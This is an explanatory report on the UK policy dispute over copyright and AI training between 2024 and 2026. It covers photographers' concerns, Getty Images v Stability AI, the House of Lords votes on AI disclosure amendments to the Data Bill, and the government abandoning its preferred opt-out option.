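Some supporters of a wider exception had no AI product to sell. Benjamin White, a former head of intellectual property at the British Library, argued that universities and the National Health Service should pay no licence fee for research. In *Copyright maximalism will stifle a research-intensive digital economy*, he pointed out that taxpayers had funded much of the academic writing that researchers wanted to mine. A university may already have paid its staff to write an article and then paid a publisher for access to it, so a mining fee would be a further charge for the same work.

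The existing exception for non-commercial research covers only some of this. If a university and a drug company want to search medical journals together for new uses of old medicines, the university may copy the articles for its own non-commercial research, but it can't pass the copies to the company. CREATe complained in its submission, *Copyright and AI*, that the exception prevents such sharing even between two universities.

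CREATe proposed to extend the exception to all research, including commercial research, until a product reaches the market. The drug company could then take part in the search, but once it sold a product based on the results, it would need licences and have to disclose its sources. Publishers and producers would also have to share their AI licensing income with authors, artists and performers. The plan would help researchers and creators, but rights holders could not refuse before their work was copied. It would also require a clear definition of when a product has reached the market, which is difficult for AI models that companies release in stages.

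Publishers replied that researchers could get licences. Conway said publishers had long supplied "high-quality content" for scientific progress as well as AI. Licensing answers the complaint that material is unavailable, but not White's complaint about paying for it again. The researchers' case is stronger than the AI companies' because it concerns work that the public has often funded, and because an exception for scientific articles would do little harm to novelists or songwriters. None of the four options treated researchers and AI companies separately, so anyone who wanted to help medical research by widening the exception had to choose Option 2 or 3, which would also have helped developers of commercial chatbots.

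### The government's impact assessment

Parliament required ministers to assess the economic effects of all four options by March 2026. Their first attempt, the *Summary assessment of options* of December 2024, had favoured Option 3. In February 2025 a University of Cambridge policy brief advised against any new exception without a robust analysis of its effect on the creative industries. The new assessment, published on 18 March 2026, favoured none of the four options. The government dropped its preferred option the same day.

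The UK government expected the licensing market to grow even under Option 0, which would leave the law unchanged, but the speed of growth would depend largely on other countries. If American courts kept allowing developers to train without permission, developers would have little reason to pay for openly available British work. If the courts ruled against them, or if website owners got better at blocking crawlers, licence sales could grow much faster. British law would continue to discourage companies from training large models in the UK, and small creative firms would still struggle to afford legal action.

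Option 1, compulsory licences, offered creators the largest possible gain but carried the largest risk. Some foreign developers might pay for licences to sell their models in Britain, while others might delay their models or leave. If they left, creators would get no fees from them, and British businesses would lose useful software. The government put the possible value of AI adoption across the economy at £55 billion to £140 billion in 2030, so even a modest delay could be expensive. It pointed out that Meta had withheld a Llama model from the EU in 2024 because of unpredictable regulation, but said the EU's transparency rules had not driven leading developers out. Large rights holders would probably gain more than individuals, and large AI companies could bear the cost more easily than small ones.

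Option 2, the broad exception, was best for AI companies and worst for licensing income. Much of the money creative firms lost would go to developers abroad, so it would be a loss to Britain and not just a transfer between British industries. In return, the country might attract more AI work, especially fine-tuning. The government cited American research that found technology firms' research spending was 5.25 per cent higher in countries with "fair use" rules. The difference is modest, and those countries may attract technology firms for other reasons. Developing a British frontier model would also require cheaper energy.

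The government couldn't say whether creators would gain or lose overall under Option 3. An opt-out that worked might push developers to buy licences. But if developers could use enough unreserved work for free, they might pay less for the rest. Option 3 would also impose the highest compliance costs on rights holders, who would have to set up their reservations and monitor them. This would be hard on a sector in which 93 per cent of businesses have fewer than ten staff. Developers might need to recheck their data before each training run.

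The government put no money figures on any of these effects, saying that the evidence and the international situation were changing too quickly. It promised a full assessment if it ever proposed a law. To cost Option 3, officials would have needed to know how many people would opt out, what developers would pay for the reserved works, and how many companies would move to Britain, but they had no good evidence on any of these. Their forecast for the AI sector shows how widely such estimates could vary. They applied growth rates of 10 to 40 per cent, based on earlier technologies such as railways and mobile phones, to one year's output and got a range of £20 billion to £90 billion for 2030.

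Leaving out the figures was more honest than choosing a number from so wide a range, but it left ministers without an answer to the economic question they had raised in 2024. The culture department had commissioned a separate cost-benefit analysis in 2025, covering the years to 2035. Towse, who had a minor part in it, doubted that cost-benefit analysis was a sound way to decide copyright policy. Analysts would need to know how a change in the law would affect people in each creative industry, and for some industries, such as advertising, she knew of no research on how licensing works.

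## Why did photographers oppose the opt-out?

Few professional photographers have arrangements as simple as the example ministers gave when they launched the consultation, of a photographer who posts pictures on her own blog and reserves her rights there. Professionals may own hundreds of thousands of pictures, many of them on clients' websites, where they can't reserve their rights. Many were also already losing commissions to image generators. Getty Images then learned in the High Court that UK copyright law might not apply to a model trained abroad, and a British opt-out would not have changed that.

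### Who spoke for photographers?

The Association of Photographers has about 3,000 members, most of them freelancers. It joined the Creative Rights in AI Coalition, whose members included Getty, and rejected the new exception within three days of the consultation's launch, according to PetaPixel's *UK Photographers Reject Government Plan to Allow AI Companies to Train* (2024). It then held a meeting for members, drafted letters for them to send to their MPs, advised them on answering the consultation and submitted its own 29-page response.

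Its chief executive, Isabelle Doran, wrote in the British Journal of Photography article *It is time for image-makers to get organised to protect themselves* that Option 1, compulsory licences, was the closest to photographers' "standard business practice" but had to come with transparency. She later told a meeting of freelance journalists that most creators' organisations had supported Option 1 even though its conditions "weren't ideal", according to London Freelance Branch's *For the future of humanity*. Doran also sat on the board of the British Copyright Council, which wrote its own submission, *BCC Copyright and AI Submission*, with its member organisations.

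The British Press Photographers' Association said in *Our response to the IPO consultation on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* that photographers especially had found it difficult to exercise their rights. CEPIC, an international association of picture agencies, republished the announcement of the newspapers' Make It Fair campaign on its website.

IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, and the PLUS Coalition, which does similar work for picture licensing, had something to gain from the government's plan. Their metadata standard already lets photographers record in a picture file whether they allow AI training, and an opt-out might have given that entry legal force. Yet they told the government that it should enforce existing law, which they said was enough for licensing.

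Photographers' views on AI varied. The magazine Amateur Photographer noted that it had published a range of opinions, "some expressing great concern, others less so".

### 440,000 pictures

Photographers can have far more works to protect than a novelist, who may have ten books. Doran told a House of Lords committee on 4 November 2025 that the average member of the Association of Photographers has about 11,000 pictures on a website or available for licensing, and an archive of around 440,000 (Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2025). If adding a reservation to each picture took ten seconds, the 11,000 would take about 31 hours and the whole archive about 30 working weeks.

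That overstates the work, because photographers' software can write the same line into thousands of files at once, and a picture that has never left the photographer's hard drive doesn't need a reservation, since no crawler can reach it. Pictures already delivered to clients are a harder problem. Doran's members work for news publishers, record companies and many other clients, and she said they had "very little control" over a picture once they had handed it over. Freelance photographers in Britain normally keep the copyright in commissioned pictures unless their contracts say otherwise. A photographer may therefore own the copyright in a portrait of a band that appears on the websites of the band, its label and three magazines, but be unable to change the settings of any of those sites.

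When people copy a picture, the photographer's credit may disappear, along with any rights reservation in the metadata. Someone who finds an unsigned paragraph can probably identify its writer by searching for a sentence from it, but a picture without a caption is harder to trace. Doran told peers about two companies, Vermillio and OpenOrigins, that said they could match pictures to their originals, but asked what a subscription would cost a photographer.

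Taking the pictures offline would be a poor solution, because clients look for photographers online. Doran compared a website to a house whose owner leaves the front door open for an estate agent, and burglars come in and take the furniture. If the photographer shuts the door, she becomes "invisible to commissioners searching online". She can sometimes block training crawlers while still admitting search crawlers, but she has to know how, and can do it only on her own site.

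Some members had good reason to think that developers had already used their work. Developers trained Stable Diffusion partly on LAION-5B, a dataset of five billion images from the web. When someone made an image dataset searchable, many members looked for their pictures and found them, though others had too many pictures to check. The photographer Julia Fullerton-Batten joined a group of artists discussing a class action against AI companies.

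### How much work had photographers lost?

In September 2024, 30 per cent of the members who answered a survey by the Association of Photographers said they had lost commissioned work to generative AI. The association repeated the survey in early 2025 and again in January 2026, when about 600 of its 3,000 members replied. PetaPixel's *58% of Photographers Have Lost Work to Generative AI* (2026) reports that 58 per cent of those who replied in January had lost work, with an average loss of £34,900.

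Members who had lost work were probably more likely to reply. But even if nobody else had lost work, the result would still mean about 350 photographers believed they had lost jobs to AI. Some could be fairly sure. One member lost a shoot to generative AI and was then asked which prompts would reproduce the style. Others would have had to guess why a client had stopped hiring them.

The money figures are much weaker, because the photographers who reported these losses also reported that their income had risen by 10 per cent in a year. Both could be true, since a photographer can lose one job to AI and find another, or raise her prices. The survey would also have missed people who had given up photography. In that case, the £34,900 is an estimate of what members might have earned, not a fall in their actual income.

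Members may also have included money that would have gone to other people in the losses they reported. One told the association about a drop of £100,000, but only about £20,000 of that was for the photography. The rest was for things like studio equipment, a producer and a stylist. The larger figure supports Doran's point that a cancelled shoot hurts a whole team, but it makes the photographer's own loss look five times as large as it was.

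PetaPixel gives the total loss as £1,012 million, but an average of £34,900 for 3,000 members comes to only about £105 million, so the decimal point is probably in the wrong place. Even the smaller total would be too high if it was calculated from the whole membership, which includes students and affiliated businesses. The association appears to have done this with the previous survey, multiplying an average loss of £14,400 by 3,000 to get £43.2 million.

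The trend is also uncertain. Doran wrote in the British Journal of Photography that the share of members losing work had increased from 30 per cent "by 21 per cent" by February 2025, which would make it 36 per cent, or 51 per cent if she meant percentage points. She told peers that the February figure was over 58 per cent. If the figure she gave peers is right, the share did not rise over the following year, although members' average estimated loss rose by 142 per cent, from £14,400 to £34,900. That increase probably explains the impossible claim in the association's press release that income was "down by 142%".

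These photographers were also unusually successful, with an average turnover of about £105,000 before costs. The results may therefore not apply to the roughly 50,000 professional photographers in England and Wales. A wedding photographer, for instance, has less to fear from an image generator than someone who photographs products for advertisements.

Independent researchers have found similar hostility to AI. In *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace*, Jiang, Taylor and Agnew (2026) surveyed 378 verified professional artists and found that most were strongly opposed to using it. This makes it less likely that the association's members held unusual opinions, but it doesn't confirm how much work they had lost. A working opt-out would not have restored much of that work.

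### What photographers asked for

In the January 2026 survey, 98.4 per cent of the members who responded wanted compensation for past infringements, and all of them wanted AI companies to be open about training on their pictures. Asked about the default, 85.3 per cent preferred an opt-in. Their association belonged to a coalition campaigning for a bigger market in licences, but 89.9 per cent of respondents said they weren't interested in licensing their pictures for machine learning.

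Doran told peers that compensation for past use had to come before any new licensing. She thought collecting societies should arrange it, because they already handle payments for large numbers of individuals, as DACS does for visual artists in Britain. Lord Knight, a Labour peer on the committee, asked whether the societies had been too slow to respond to AI. Doran replied that AI companies would not negotiate. She had heard privately that one obstacle was the societies' lack of pictures to supply, since photographers give them permission to sell licences but not the pictures themselves. A developer that wants a large, well-labelled collection would find it easier to go to an agency.

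Getty is such an agency, and its interests differ from those of a freelancer. Shortly before Doran gave evidence, it agreed a licensing deal with the AI search company Perplexity. She complained that neither individual creators nor their representatives had been "at those tables". In June 2026 Getty announced another deal, which allowed OpenAI to display its pictures. Gould (2026) wrote in *Why is the world's largest image library partnering with OpenAI?* that this deal raised questions about the fair treatment of artists. A law that strengthened Getty's position would help the photographers it represents only if their contracts gave them a reasonable share.

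Doran wanted the law to require companies to use existing tools to protect credits. She said a government-backed "copyright hub" had failed about a decade earlier partly because large technology companies refused to adopt its watermark for identifying pictures. Many well-known companies had signed up to C2PA, a newer standard for recording where an image came from, but she believed only one social media platform showed that information to users. Her members also wanted compulsory labels on AI-generated images.

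Doran wanted developers to disclose which works they had used, and how and where they had obtained them. She compared this to a food label, which lists the ingredients without giving away the recipe. She also asked for the model's weights, the numerical settings that training produces, but these would be less useful to a photographer because nobody can read a list of pictures from them. Getty still had to go to court even though Stability had already let anyone download the weights of Stable Diffusion.

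Doran's most ambitious demand was for a personality right, which usually means a legal right over the use of one's own face and voice. She wanted it to cover a photographer's style too, and to build on the law against passing off, which stops traders from presenting their goods as someone else's. Copyright has never protected style, so a client can ask a generator for a picture "in the style of" a named photographer even if the developer paid for every image it used. Lord Knight warned that the proposed right would cause problems for satire. Doran suggested exceptions for news reporting and personal use but didn't explain how the law would treat a young photographer who had learned by imitating an older one.

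### Getty Images v Stability AI

Getty's case against Stability AI, which began in 2023, seemed likely to settle whether training on copyright pictures needed a licence. Getty claimed that Stability had copied millions of its images, with their captions and metadata, to train Stable Diffusion. According to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd*, Getty also complained about generated images that reproduced its content, and about infringement of its database rights and trade marks.

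To win its training claim, Getty had to prove that the copying took place in the UK. The trial opened in June 2025, and Getty pursued the claim while witnesses were cross-examined but abandoned it in closing submissions. By then it accepted that it could not prove where the training had happened, according to the law firm Shepherd and Wedderburn. Abandoning the training claim also ended the database claim. The judge, Joanna Smith, later dismissed the abandoned claims but insisted that her order record how they had ended. She explained in the High Court's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025) that she did not want anyone to suggest the court had ruled on them.

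Getty's main remaining copyright argument was about imports. It is unlawful to import an "infringing copy" into the UK for business, such as a pirated DVD made overseas, if the importer knows, or has reason to believe, that it is one. The law also treats an imported article as an infringing copy if making it in the UK would have infringed copyright. According to Slaughter and May, another law firm, Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was an "article", that people had imported it by downloading it, and that making it in Britain would have infringed Getty's copyright. Getty did not argue that the model contained any of its pictures, and said that the law didn't require an infringing copy to contain them.

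On 4 November 2025, the day Doran gave evidence to the Lords, the High Court rejected that argument. It accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could be an article, but held that an infringing copy had to be a copy. Stable Diffusion was not one because it "does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works (and has never done so)", as quoted in DWF's *The first major UK ruling on generative AI and IP rights* (2025). Getty won only a small part of its trade mark claim, over generated images that bore its watermarks, and the judge called that infringement "historic and extremely limited".

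The court ordered Getty to pay 69.4 per cent of Stability's costs, including about £4.4 million on account, according to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*. In a statement carried by BusinessCloud, Getty said that even "well-resourced companies" struggled to protect their work without transparency rules, and that it had spent millions of pounds pursuing only one AI company. This is a strong argument for disclosure, because a freelancer could not have afforded a trial. But disclosure might not have won the case. If Stability had been obliged to reveal where it trained its model, Getty could have learned much earlier, and more cheaply, whether it had a claim in Britain, but it would still have had no claim if the training took place in America.

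### Training abroad

Suppose a photographer in Leeds puts a portrait on her website, and a company in California copies it and trains an image generator on it there. UK copyright law covers copying in the UK, so she can't sue over the training under UK law. She could sue in America, where the company would probably argue that its copying was fair use. If people in Britain then download the finished model, the Getty ruling suggests that they aren't importing an infringing copy. If the company keeps the model on its own computers and lets British customers use it over the internet, it is even harder to argue that anyone has imported anything.

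She might still have a claim if the generator produced something very like her portrait for a customer in Britain, but she would have to find the picture first. Doran said image generators produce about 34 million pictures a day and compared the search to looking for a needle in a haystack.

Doran had also told peers that technology companies flouted UK copyright law by training overseas, but such companies may not be breaking it. The University of London's *AI, Copyright and the Limits of UK Law* (2026) concluded from the Getty case that a company can train abroad and remain outside UK copyright law. Option 3 would not have closed this gap, although ministers hoped it would bring training to Britain. The law firm Mills & Reeve thought the Getty ruling could instead encourage developers to train elsewhere.

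The Court of Appeal could change this. Smith gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025, saying that no court had considered the question before and that "reasonable lawyers may differ" on it. She refused Stability permission to challenge the trade mark findings. The appeal came to court in 2026, and Hogan Lovells' case summary lists it as pending.

Lawyers disagreed about what the appeal would cover. Mills & Reeve thought the judges would probably consider both whether an infringing copy must be an actual copy and whether Stable Diffusion contained copies of Getty's pictures. Popple and Acton (2026), of Taylor Wessing, expected the judges not to consider the second question. Their view fits better with Smith's description of the appeal as "a pure question of law" and with the way Getty had argued its case.

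A victory for Getty would matter for many models besides Stable Diffusion, since most generative models are trained outside the UK. According to Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal copyright aspects*, if the judges accepted Getty's reading of "infringing copy", they would have to decide whether making the model in Britain would have infringed copyright. That could revive, for imported models, much of the question about training that Getty had dropped at trial.

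Campaigners didn't want to depend on the courts. Owen Meredith of the News Media Association, who gave evidence alongside Doran, said he could think of no other supply chain in which goods stolen in Britain could go abroad, become part of a finished product and return for sale. The comparison makes the unfairness easy to see, but it assumes the two points on which Getty's case had failed, that the goods were taken in Britain and that the product still contained them. Meredith wanted ministers to declare that any developer selling in the UK must negotiate with rights holders, and to legislate if developers refused. The threat of legislation mattered more, because a declaration couldn't extend the reach of the 1988 Act.

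## How did the dispute hold up the Data Bill in Parliament?

Between January and June 2025, the House of Lords voted five times for amendments to the Data Bill that were meant to make AI developers disclose which copyright works they had used. The government used its majority in the House of Commons to remove or reject every one, and the bill became law on 19 June without a disclosure duty. The dispute delayed the bill by about a month. The peers did get a deadline for ministers to publish an economic assessment and a report on copyright and AI.

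### Why the Data Bill?

The government introduced the bill in October 2024, two months before it opened the consultation on the opt-out. The bill was long and mostly technical. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, the minister in charge of it in the Lords, presented it on 19 November and went through eight parts, which dealt with digital identity checks, a map of underground pipes and cables, NHS computer systems and much else. No part of it changed copyright law, and it never contained the opt-out.

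Beeban Kidron, the film director whose amendments the musicians backed, led the campaign to add copyright to the bill. She sits in the Lords as a crossbencher, or independent peer. She also chairs the 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for children's rights online, and advises an institute for AI ethics at Oxford. She supported much of the bill, including a measure she had fought for that would help coroners preserve online data after a child's death. But in the November debate, reproduced from the official record, Hansard, in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024), she asked why the bill was "silent on data scraping". AI developers were scraping vast amounts of data, and she thought a new data law should deal with that.

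The Data Bill was also the best opportunity available because it was a government bill on a related subject. Parliament can't amend a consultation paper, and a peer outside government has little chance of getting her own bill passed. Kidron had already tried this approach with a copyright amendment to a bill on digital markets. In January 2024 Jones, then in opposition, had said she hoped that bill would "deliver that long-overdue copyright protection that we all seek", as Kidron later reminded her.

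Lord Knight, a Labour peer, explained why the bill caused so much trouble even though he didn't think it did "active harm" to the creative sector. He said the sector's trust in the government had collapsed because the consultation "preferred the wrong option", so ministers' reassurances no longer counted for much (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate* (2025)).

### How the two Houses exchanged amendments

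A bill normally becomes law only when both Houses agree on the same text. This one started in the Lords, and peers sent it to the Commons with Kidron's first amendments, which MPs removed. The bill then entered the stage politicians call ping-pong, in which the Houses argue only about the points on which they still differ. Each could accept the other's wording, reject it with a reason, or offer an alternative "in lieu". Kidron's three later amendments were numbered 49B, 49D and 49F because they were successive replacements for wording that MPs had removed with their own amendment 49.

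The table below shows the main votes. The Lords figures come from the official division records, such as UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). Two of the Commons figures come from Beyond the Vote's *Motion to Disagree with the Lords in their Amendment 49F* (2025) and its page on Amendment 49D.

| Date (2025) | House | Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 January | Lords | Add Kidron's first package | 145 | 126 |
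| 12 May | Lords | Propose 49B | 272 | 125 |
| 14 May | Commons | Reject 49B | 297 | 168 |
| 19 May | Lords | Propose 49D | 289 | 118 |
| 22 May | Commons | Reject 49D | 195 | 124 |
| 2 June | Lords | Propose 49F | 242 | 116 |
| 3 June | Commons | Reject 49F | 317 | 185 |
| 4 June | Lords | Insist on 49F | 221 | 116 |

For 14 May, TheyWorkForYou's *House of Commons* (2025), which counts MPs by name, has 294 in favour of rejection instead of 297.

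### What would the first amendments have required?

Kidron's January package was the most ambitious. It would have required companies that ran web crawlers or AI models for British users to comply with UK copyright law wherever they did their copying, to identify their crawlers, and to disclose what they had scraped. The Information Commissioner, who regulates data protection, would have enforced the rules. According to Alliance News' *UK government defeat in Lords over protecting copyright from AI* (2025), Kidron told peers that the amendments would help enforce existing property rights.

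After MPs removed the package, ministers added two clauses promising an economic impact assessment and a report within 12 months of the bill becoming law. Kidron thought this was no substitute. Her next amendment, 49B, concentrated on disclosure and left out the general duty to obey UK copyright law.

Amendment 49B would have required AI companies with a significant number of British users to publish information about their training data and give copyright owners a way to find each of their works in it. The companies would also have had to name their crawlers, say who was responsible for them and explain what each was for. Ministers would have had 12 months to put draft regulations before Parliament. They could have made the rules lighter for small companies, but would have had to provide for enforcement, including fines.

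Peers passed 49B on 12 May, just after the artists' letter to the prime minister. Those in favour included 156 Conservatives, 53 Liberal Democrats and 39 crossbenchers, but only seven Labour peers. Lionel Tarassenko, who had signed the AI founders' letter against the amendments, was one of three crossbenchers who voted with the government.

### Financial privilege

MPs rejected Lords amendment 49B using financial privilege, which is based on the Commons' right to the final say on taxes and public spending. When a Lords amendment would cost public money, MPs can reject it on that ground alone, without discussing its merits in their reply. By convention the Lords then doesn't insist on the same amendment, though it may propose a different one.

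Kidron rewrote the amendment to meet the objection. Under 49D, ministers could have decided whether and how to enforce the rules. The novelist would still have received "clear, relevant, accurate and accessible information" that let her identify whether the company had used her work and how it had obtained it, which would matter if the copy came from a pirate library. But the company would no longer have had to publish details of its crawlers. Ministers would also have had longer to produce draft regulations, with a deadline of six months after their own report, or up to 18 months after the bill became law.

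The new version won more Labour support, with 18 Labour peers voting for it on 19 May. MPs rejected it three days later, again because it "would involve charges on public funds", and gave no further reason, according to the House of Lords' *Commons Disagreement with Lords Amendment with a Reason* (2025).

One MP complained that the amendment didn't require the government to spend anything. The deputy speaker correctly replied that this was a matter for the chair, not for ministers, but MPs were still free to accept it. She had said at the start of the debate that if they did, she would record that the Commons had waived its privilege. The government chose to ask its MPs to reject the amendment. As a result, peers who had asked about disclosure twice received a reply about public money.

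### The wrong bill?

On 22 May, Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, made ministers' fullest case on the substance of the dispute, in a speech that took up 33 minutes of a one-hour debate. According to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025), he said that the bill "was never intended to be about" AI and copyright, and challenged an MP to read out any part of it that damaged the creative industries.

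He was right that the bill didn't weaken copyright, but his claim that it did "not mention AI or copyright" was hard to defend. Two weeks earlier his colleague Chris Bryant had amended the bill's long title, the formal statement of what it covers, to include "works protected by copyright and the development of artificial intelligence systems" (TheyWorkForYou). The bill also contained the government's own clauses on the subject. Kidron pointed out that the parliamentary officials who advise on amendments had raised no problem with hers, and said the only obstacle was "political will".

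The government also argued that peers were prejudging the consultation. Officials were still reading 11,500 responses, and ministers wanted to deal with disclosure, licensing, enforcement and technical standards together. Jones told the Lords that "jumping the gun on one issue" would make it harder to get the others right. Kyle said he was setting up working groups from both industries and asked for "a degree of trust".

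Kidron answered that disclosure was a separate problem. Ministers kept saying that copyright law still applied, and she agreed, but "what you cannot see, you cannot enforce" (Parallel Parliament). This was the stronger argument. The government had already said that transparency was essential, so a duty to provide it would have settled little still in dispute except the timing. How much detail to require was a harder question, and 49D left ministers to decide most of that after their report. Kidron was less convincing when she said that most of the 11,500 respondents would be glad if the government acted at once. That was probably true of the creators, but many of the developers who replied objected to detailed disclosure.

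Ministers also disagreed about how clear the law was. The consultation had justified reform partly on the ground that copyright law was unclear, but Kyle told MPs that it was "very certain" but "not fit for purpose". Less than two weeks later, Jones told peers it was "complex and disputed". The clarity of the law mattered in deciding whether Britain needed a new exception or better enforcement.

In his speech, Kyle regretted that the consultation and the bill had "collided", and that he had seemed to take sides by naming a preferred option. He said he had believed the opt-out could bring the two industries together, but conceded, "I now accept that that is not the case". A Labour MP had asked him to confirm that he had abandoned the opt-out, but he stopped short of saying so.

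Few Labour MPs defended Kyle. A peer who watched the debate counted 13 interventions, nine from Labour backbenchers, and said that every one expressed some concern. Most of the Labour speakers were friendly, and several praised Kyle's tone, but they wanted to know what would happen if voluntary disclosure failed. Polly Billington asked him to put reserve powers in the bill so that ministers could act before a full copyright law was ready. Kyle replied that his successors might use such powers in very different ways, which would create instability. The objection has some force, but it applies to many powers that Parliament gives ministers.

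### From regulations to a draft bill

Kidron's last amendment, 49F, would have required much less. Within three months of publishing their report, ministers would have had to tell the Commons how much copyright infringement they thought AI developers were committing and what harm it did. On the same day, they would have had to publish a draft bill on transparency for committees of both Houses to examine. The draft bill had to provide for enforcement and, unlike 49D, cover the identity of any third parties that supplied the training data. But a draft bill has no legal force, so the novelist would have received nothing from the chatbot company unless Parliament later passed an actual bill.

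When peers debated 49F on 2 June, Jones offered three concessions, according to Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025). The government would publish its assessment and report within nine months instead of 12. The report would also cover models trained overseas and how to enforce the rules. If the documents weren't ready after six months, ministers would update Parliament on their progress. Kidron welcomed the changes but said they did "not add up to a real change", and complained that she was hearing of them for the first time.

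Peers supported her for different reasons. Lord Forsyth, a Conservative, saw the issue as a matter of private property. Lord Cashman, a former actor, said that reassurances didn't pay the rent but royalties did. The novelist Lord Dobbs wondered whether ministers had made secret promises about AI during trade talks with the United States, which Jones later denied. Another author said that AI companies had bought one of his 20 books for about £3,000 and that he was keen for them to buy the other 19. Lord Vaizey, a former Conservative minister, backed the amendment but doubted that the creative industries would collapse without it or that it would halt British AI.

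Lord Liddle, one of the few Labour backbenchers to defend the government, told Kidron that she had already won the argument, because no government could now ignore her concerns. She replied that winning would mean getting one of her amendments into the bill.

The Commons rejected 49F the next day, saying that the statement was unnecessary given the promised report and that it was "not appropriate" to require draft legislation within three months. This time MPs did not invoke financial privilege, which concerns public money, so the Lords was free to send the same amendment back, which it had not done before.

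### Why did the Lords give way?

A bill falls if each House insists on its position and neither offers an alternative. The Commons can eventually pass most bills without the Lords' consent under the Parliament Acts, but only if they began in the Commons, and this one had begun in the Lords. On 4 June Jones warned peers that they were close to destroying a bill that was worth £10 billion to the economy and would also create new offences against sexual deepfakes and help bereaved parents. Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025) includes her speech.

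Kidron resented the suggestion, since she had campaigned for the measure on bereaved parents herself. She explained that insisting on 49F once would kill the bill only if MPs neither accepted it nor offered an alternative. She also promised not to press the matter again, whatever they decided. That persuaded hesitant peers that they could vote for her without starting an endless fight, but the government now knew it needed to hold out only once more.

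Kidron's majority in the Lords was shrinking. The Conservative front bench had said it would not take part in "protracted ping-pong" and would respect the elected House. The number of Conservative peers voting with her fell from 156 on 12 May to 83 on 4 June. To defeat the government again, she would have needed peers who were willing to lose the whole bill over one amendment, and few had said they were.

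On 10 June the Commons rejected 49F again and offered the Lords the government's earlier concessions, this time as amendments. Jones admitted the next day that she had already put the same concessions to peers. The composer Lord Berkeley of Knighton tabled a last alternative but withdrew it during the debate, according to Decision Marketing's *Four years in the making, UK data reforms are passed*, and the Lords accepted the government's text. Five days later, in *Letter from Baroness Jones to Lord Forsyth*, Jones (2025) corrected an answer from that debate in which she had seemed to say that the government already had a specific legal power over transparency.

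### Sections 135 to 137

The new Act's three sections on AI and copyright place duties only on the technology secretary, not on AI developers. Section 135 required an assessment of the economic impact of each option in the consultation. Section 136 required a report on disclosure, licensing, enforcement, technical tools for controlling access to works, and the effect of copyright on developers' access to data. The report also had to cover models trained abroad. Both documents were due within nine months, which the UK government took to mean by 18 March 2026. Section 137 required a progress statement after six months, which ministers published in December 2025.

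The campaign clearly lost on disclosure. If Amendment 49D had become law, ministers would have had to lay draft regulations by September 2026, six months after they published the report. Even Amendment 49F would have produced a draft bill by June.

The deadline mattered more than it seemed to, because without a date in law, ministers could have left the consultation unanswered for as long as the dispute remained awkward. Campaigners also knew when the government would have to publish, and Newton-Rex released the empty book eight days before that date. Ministers had already offered a 12-month limit before ping-pong began. The later votes shortened that limit by three months and widened the report's scope.

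The Act set a deadline for two documents but did not require ministers to choose an option. They met the deadline on the last day without choosing one. In April 2026 ministers were asked in a Lords written question whether an assessment with no preferred option satisfied section 135. Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied that the section had required an assessment of each option (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

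## Why did the government drop its preferred option?

The government retreated in two steps, probably for different reasons. In the spring of 2025 it stopped favouring Option 3, the opt-out, under pressure from creators, peers and its own MPs. It then looked for an alternative but still hadn't chosen one by 18 March 2026, when it told Parliament that it "no longer has a preferred option", though it had not ruled out the opt-out. By then ministers were also citing limited evidence, unsettled law abroad and objections from the AI industry.

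### Peter Kyle backs away

In March 2025, a month after the consultation closed, technology secretary Peter Kyle was still trying to avoid taking sides between the AI and creative sectors. He said he would "not pit one against the other", according to City AM's *Tech secretary pledges to not pit AI against creatives amid copyright row*.

The first clear sign of retreat came on 5 May, when *Ministers reconsider changes to copyright law after backlash* (Courea and Milmo, 2025) reported, citing a source close to Kyle, that the opt-out was no longer his preferred option but one of several he was considering. The next day Complete Music Update (2025), a music industry news site, reported that ministers would not favour any option until they had worked through the responses. It described the change as an attempt to placate MPs who wanted copyright measures in the Data Bill, which the Commons was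 about to debate.

Later that month Kyle told MPs he no longer believed the opt-out could bring the two industries together. LBC's *Minister says AI ‘does lie’ but defends Government amid copyright row* (2025) reports that on 8 June he told the BBC he had "mistakenly" called it his preferred option and had "gone back to the drawing board". He made this sound like a mistake of presentation, saying he had given the opt-out more prominence than some creatives wanted, and didn't say it was a bad policy.

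### Liz Kendall's "reset"

By the time Liz Kendall replaced Kyle in September 2025, the government had largely abandoned its preference. On 10 September the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told a committee of MPs that the government no longer had a preferred option, according to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *AI, copyright and the creative industries* (2026).

Kendall mainly changed the tone. In November she said she was "resetting the discussion" and sympathised with creators' complaints, but warned there was "a lot of detail to work out here". In *Technology Secretary Liz Kendall ready to reset discussion on AI* (2025), Complete Music Update told readers not to expect a quick change in the law.

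The government had also changed how it consulted the two sides. Ministers held two meetings with creative, media and AI representatives and academics in July, and a third in September. Officials then set up four working groups, with more than 50 members in total, on technical standards, transparency, licensing and wider support for creators. All four met between 24 November and 4 December, nine months after the consultation had closed. Nandy later said these talks had replaced "two very antagonistic poles" with a broad consensus about what government should do and what it should leave to industry. There was still no consensus on whether developers should need a licence.

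### What did the consultation show?

On 15 December 2025 ministers published the progress statement that the Data (Use and Access) Act required. About 80 officials had read the consultation responses, without using AI or other automated tools, and recorded the arguments in each. In the statement, ministers reported the preferences of people who had used the online form. In its March 2026 report, the government counted 11,520 responses, 10,110 through the form and 1,410 by email. It also tried to count the preferences expressed in the emails.

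| Preference | Online form only | With emails |
|---|---|---|
| Option 0: no change | 7% | 10% |
| Option 1: licences in all cases | 88% | 81% |
| Option 2: broad exception | 0.5% | Not stated |
| Option 3: exception with opt-out | 3% | 3% |
| No preference | 1.5% | Not stated |

The two columns differ because people who emailed were less likely to choose Option 1. If the second column covers everyone who replied, about three in ten emails supported Option 0. The difference matters little, since many supporters of Option 1 also wanted to keep the existing law and add a duty of disclosure.

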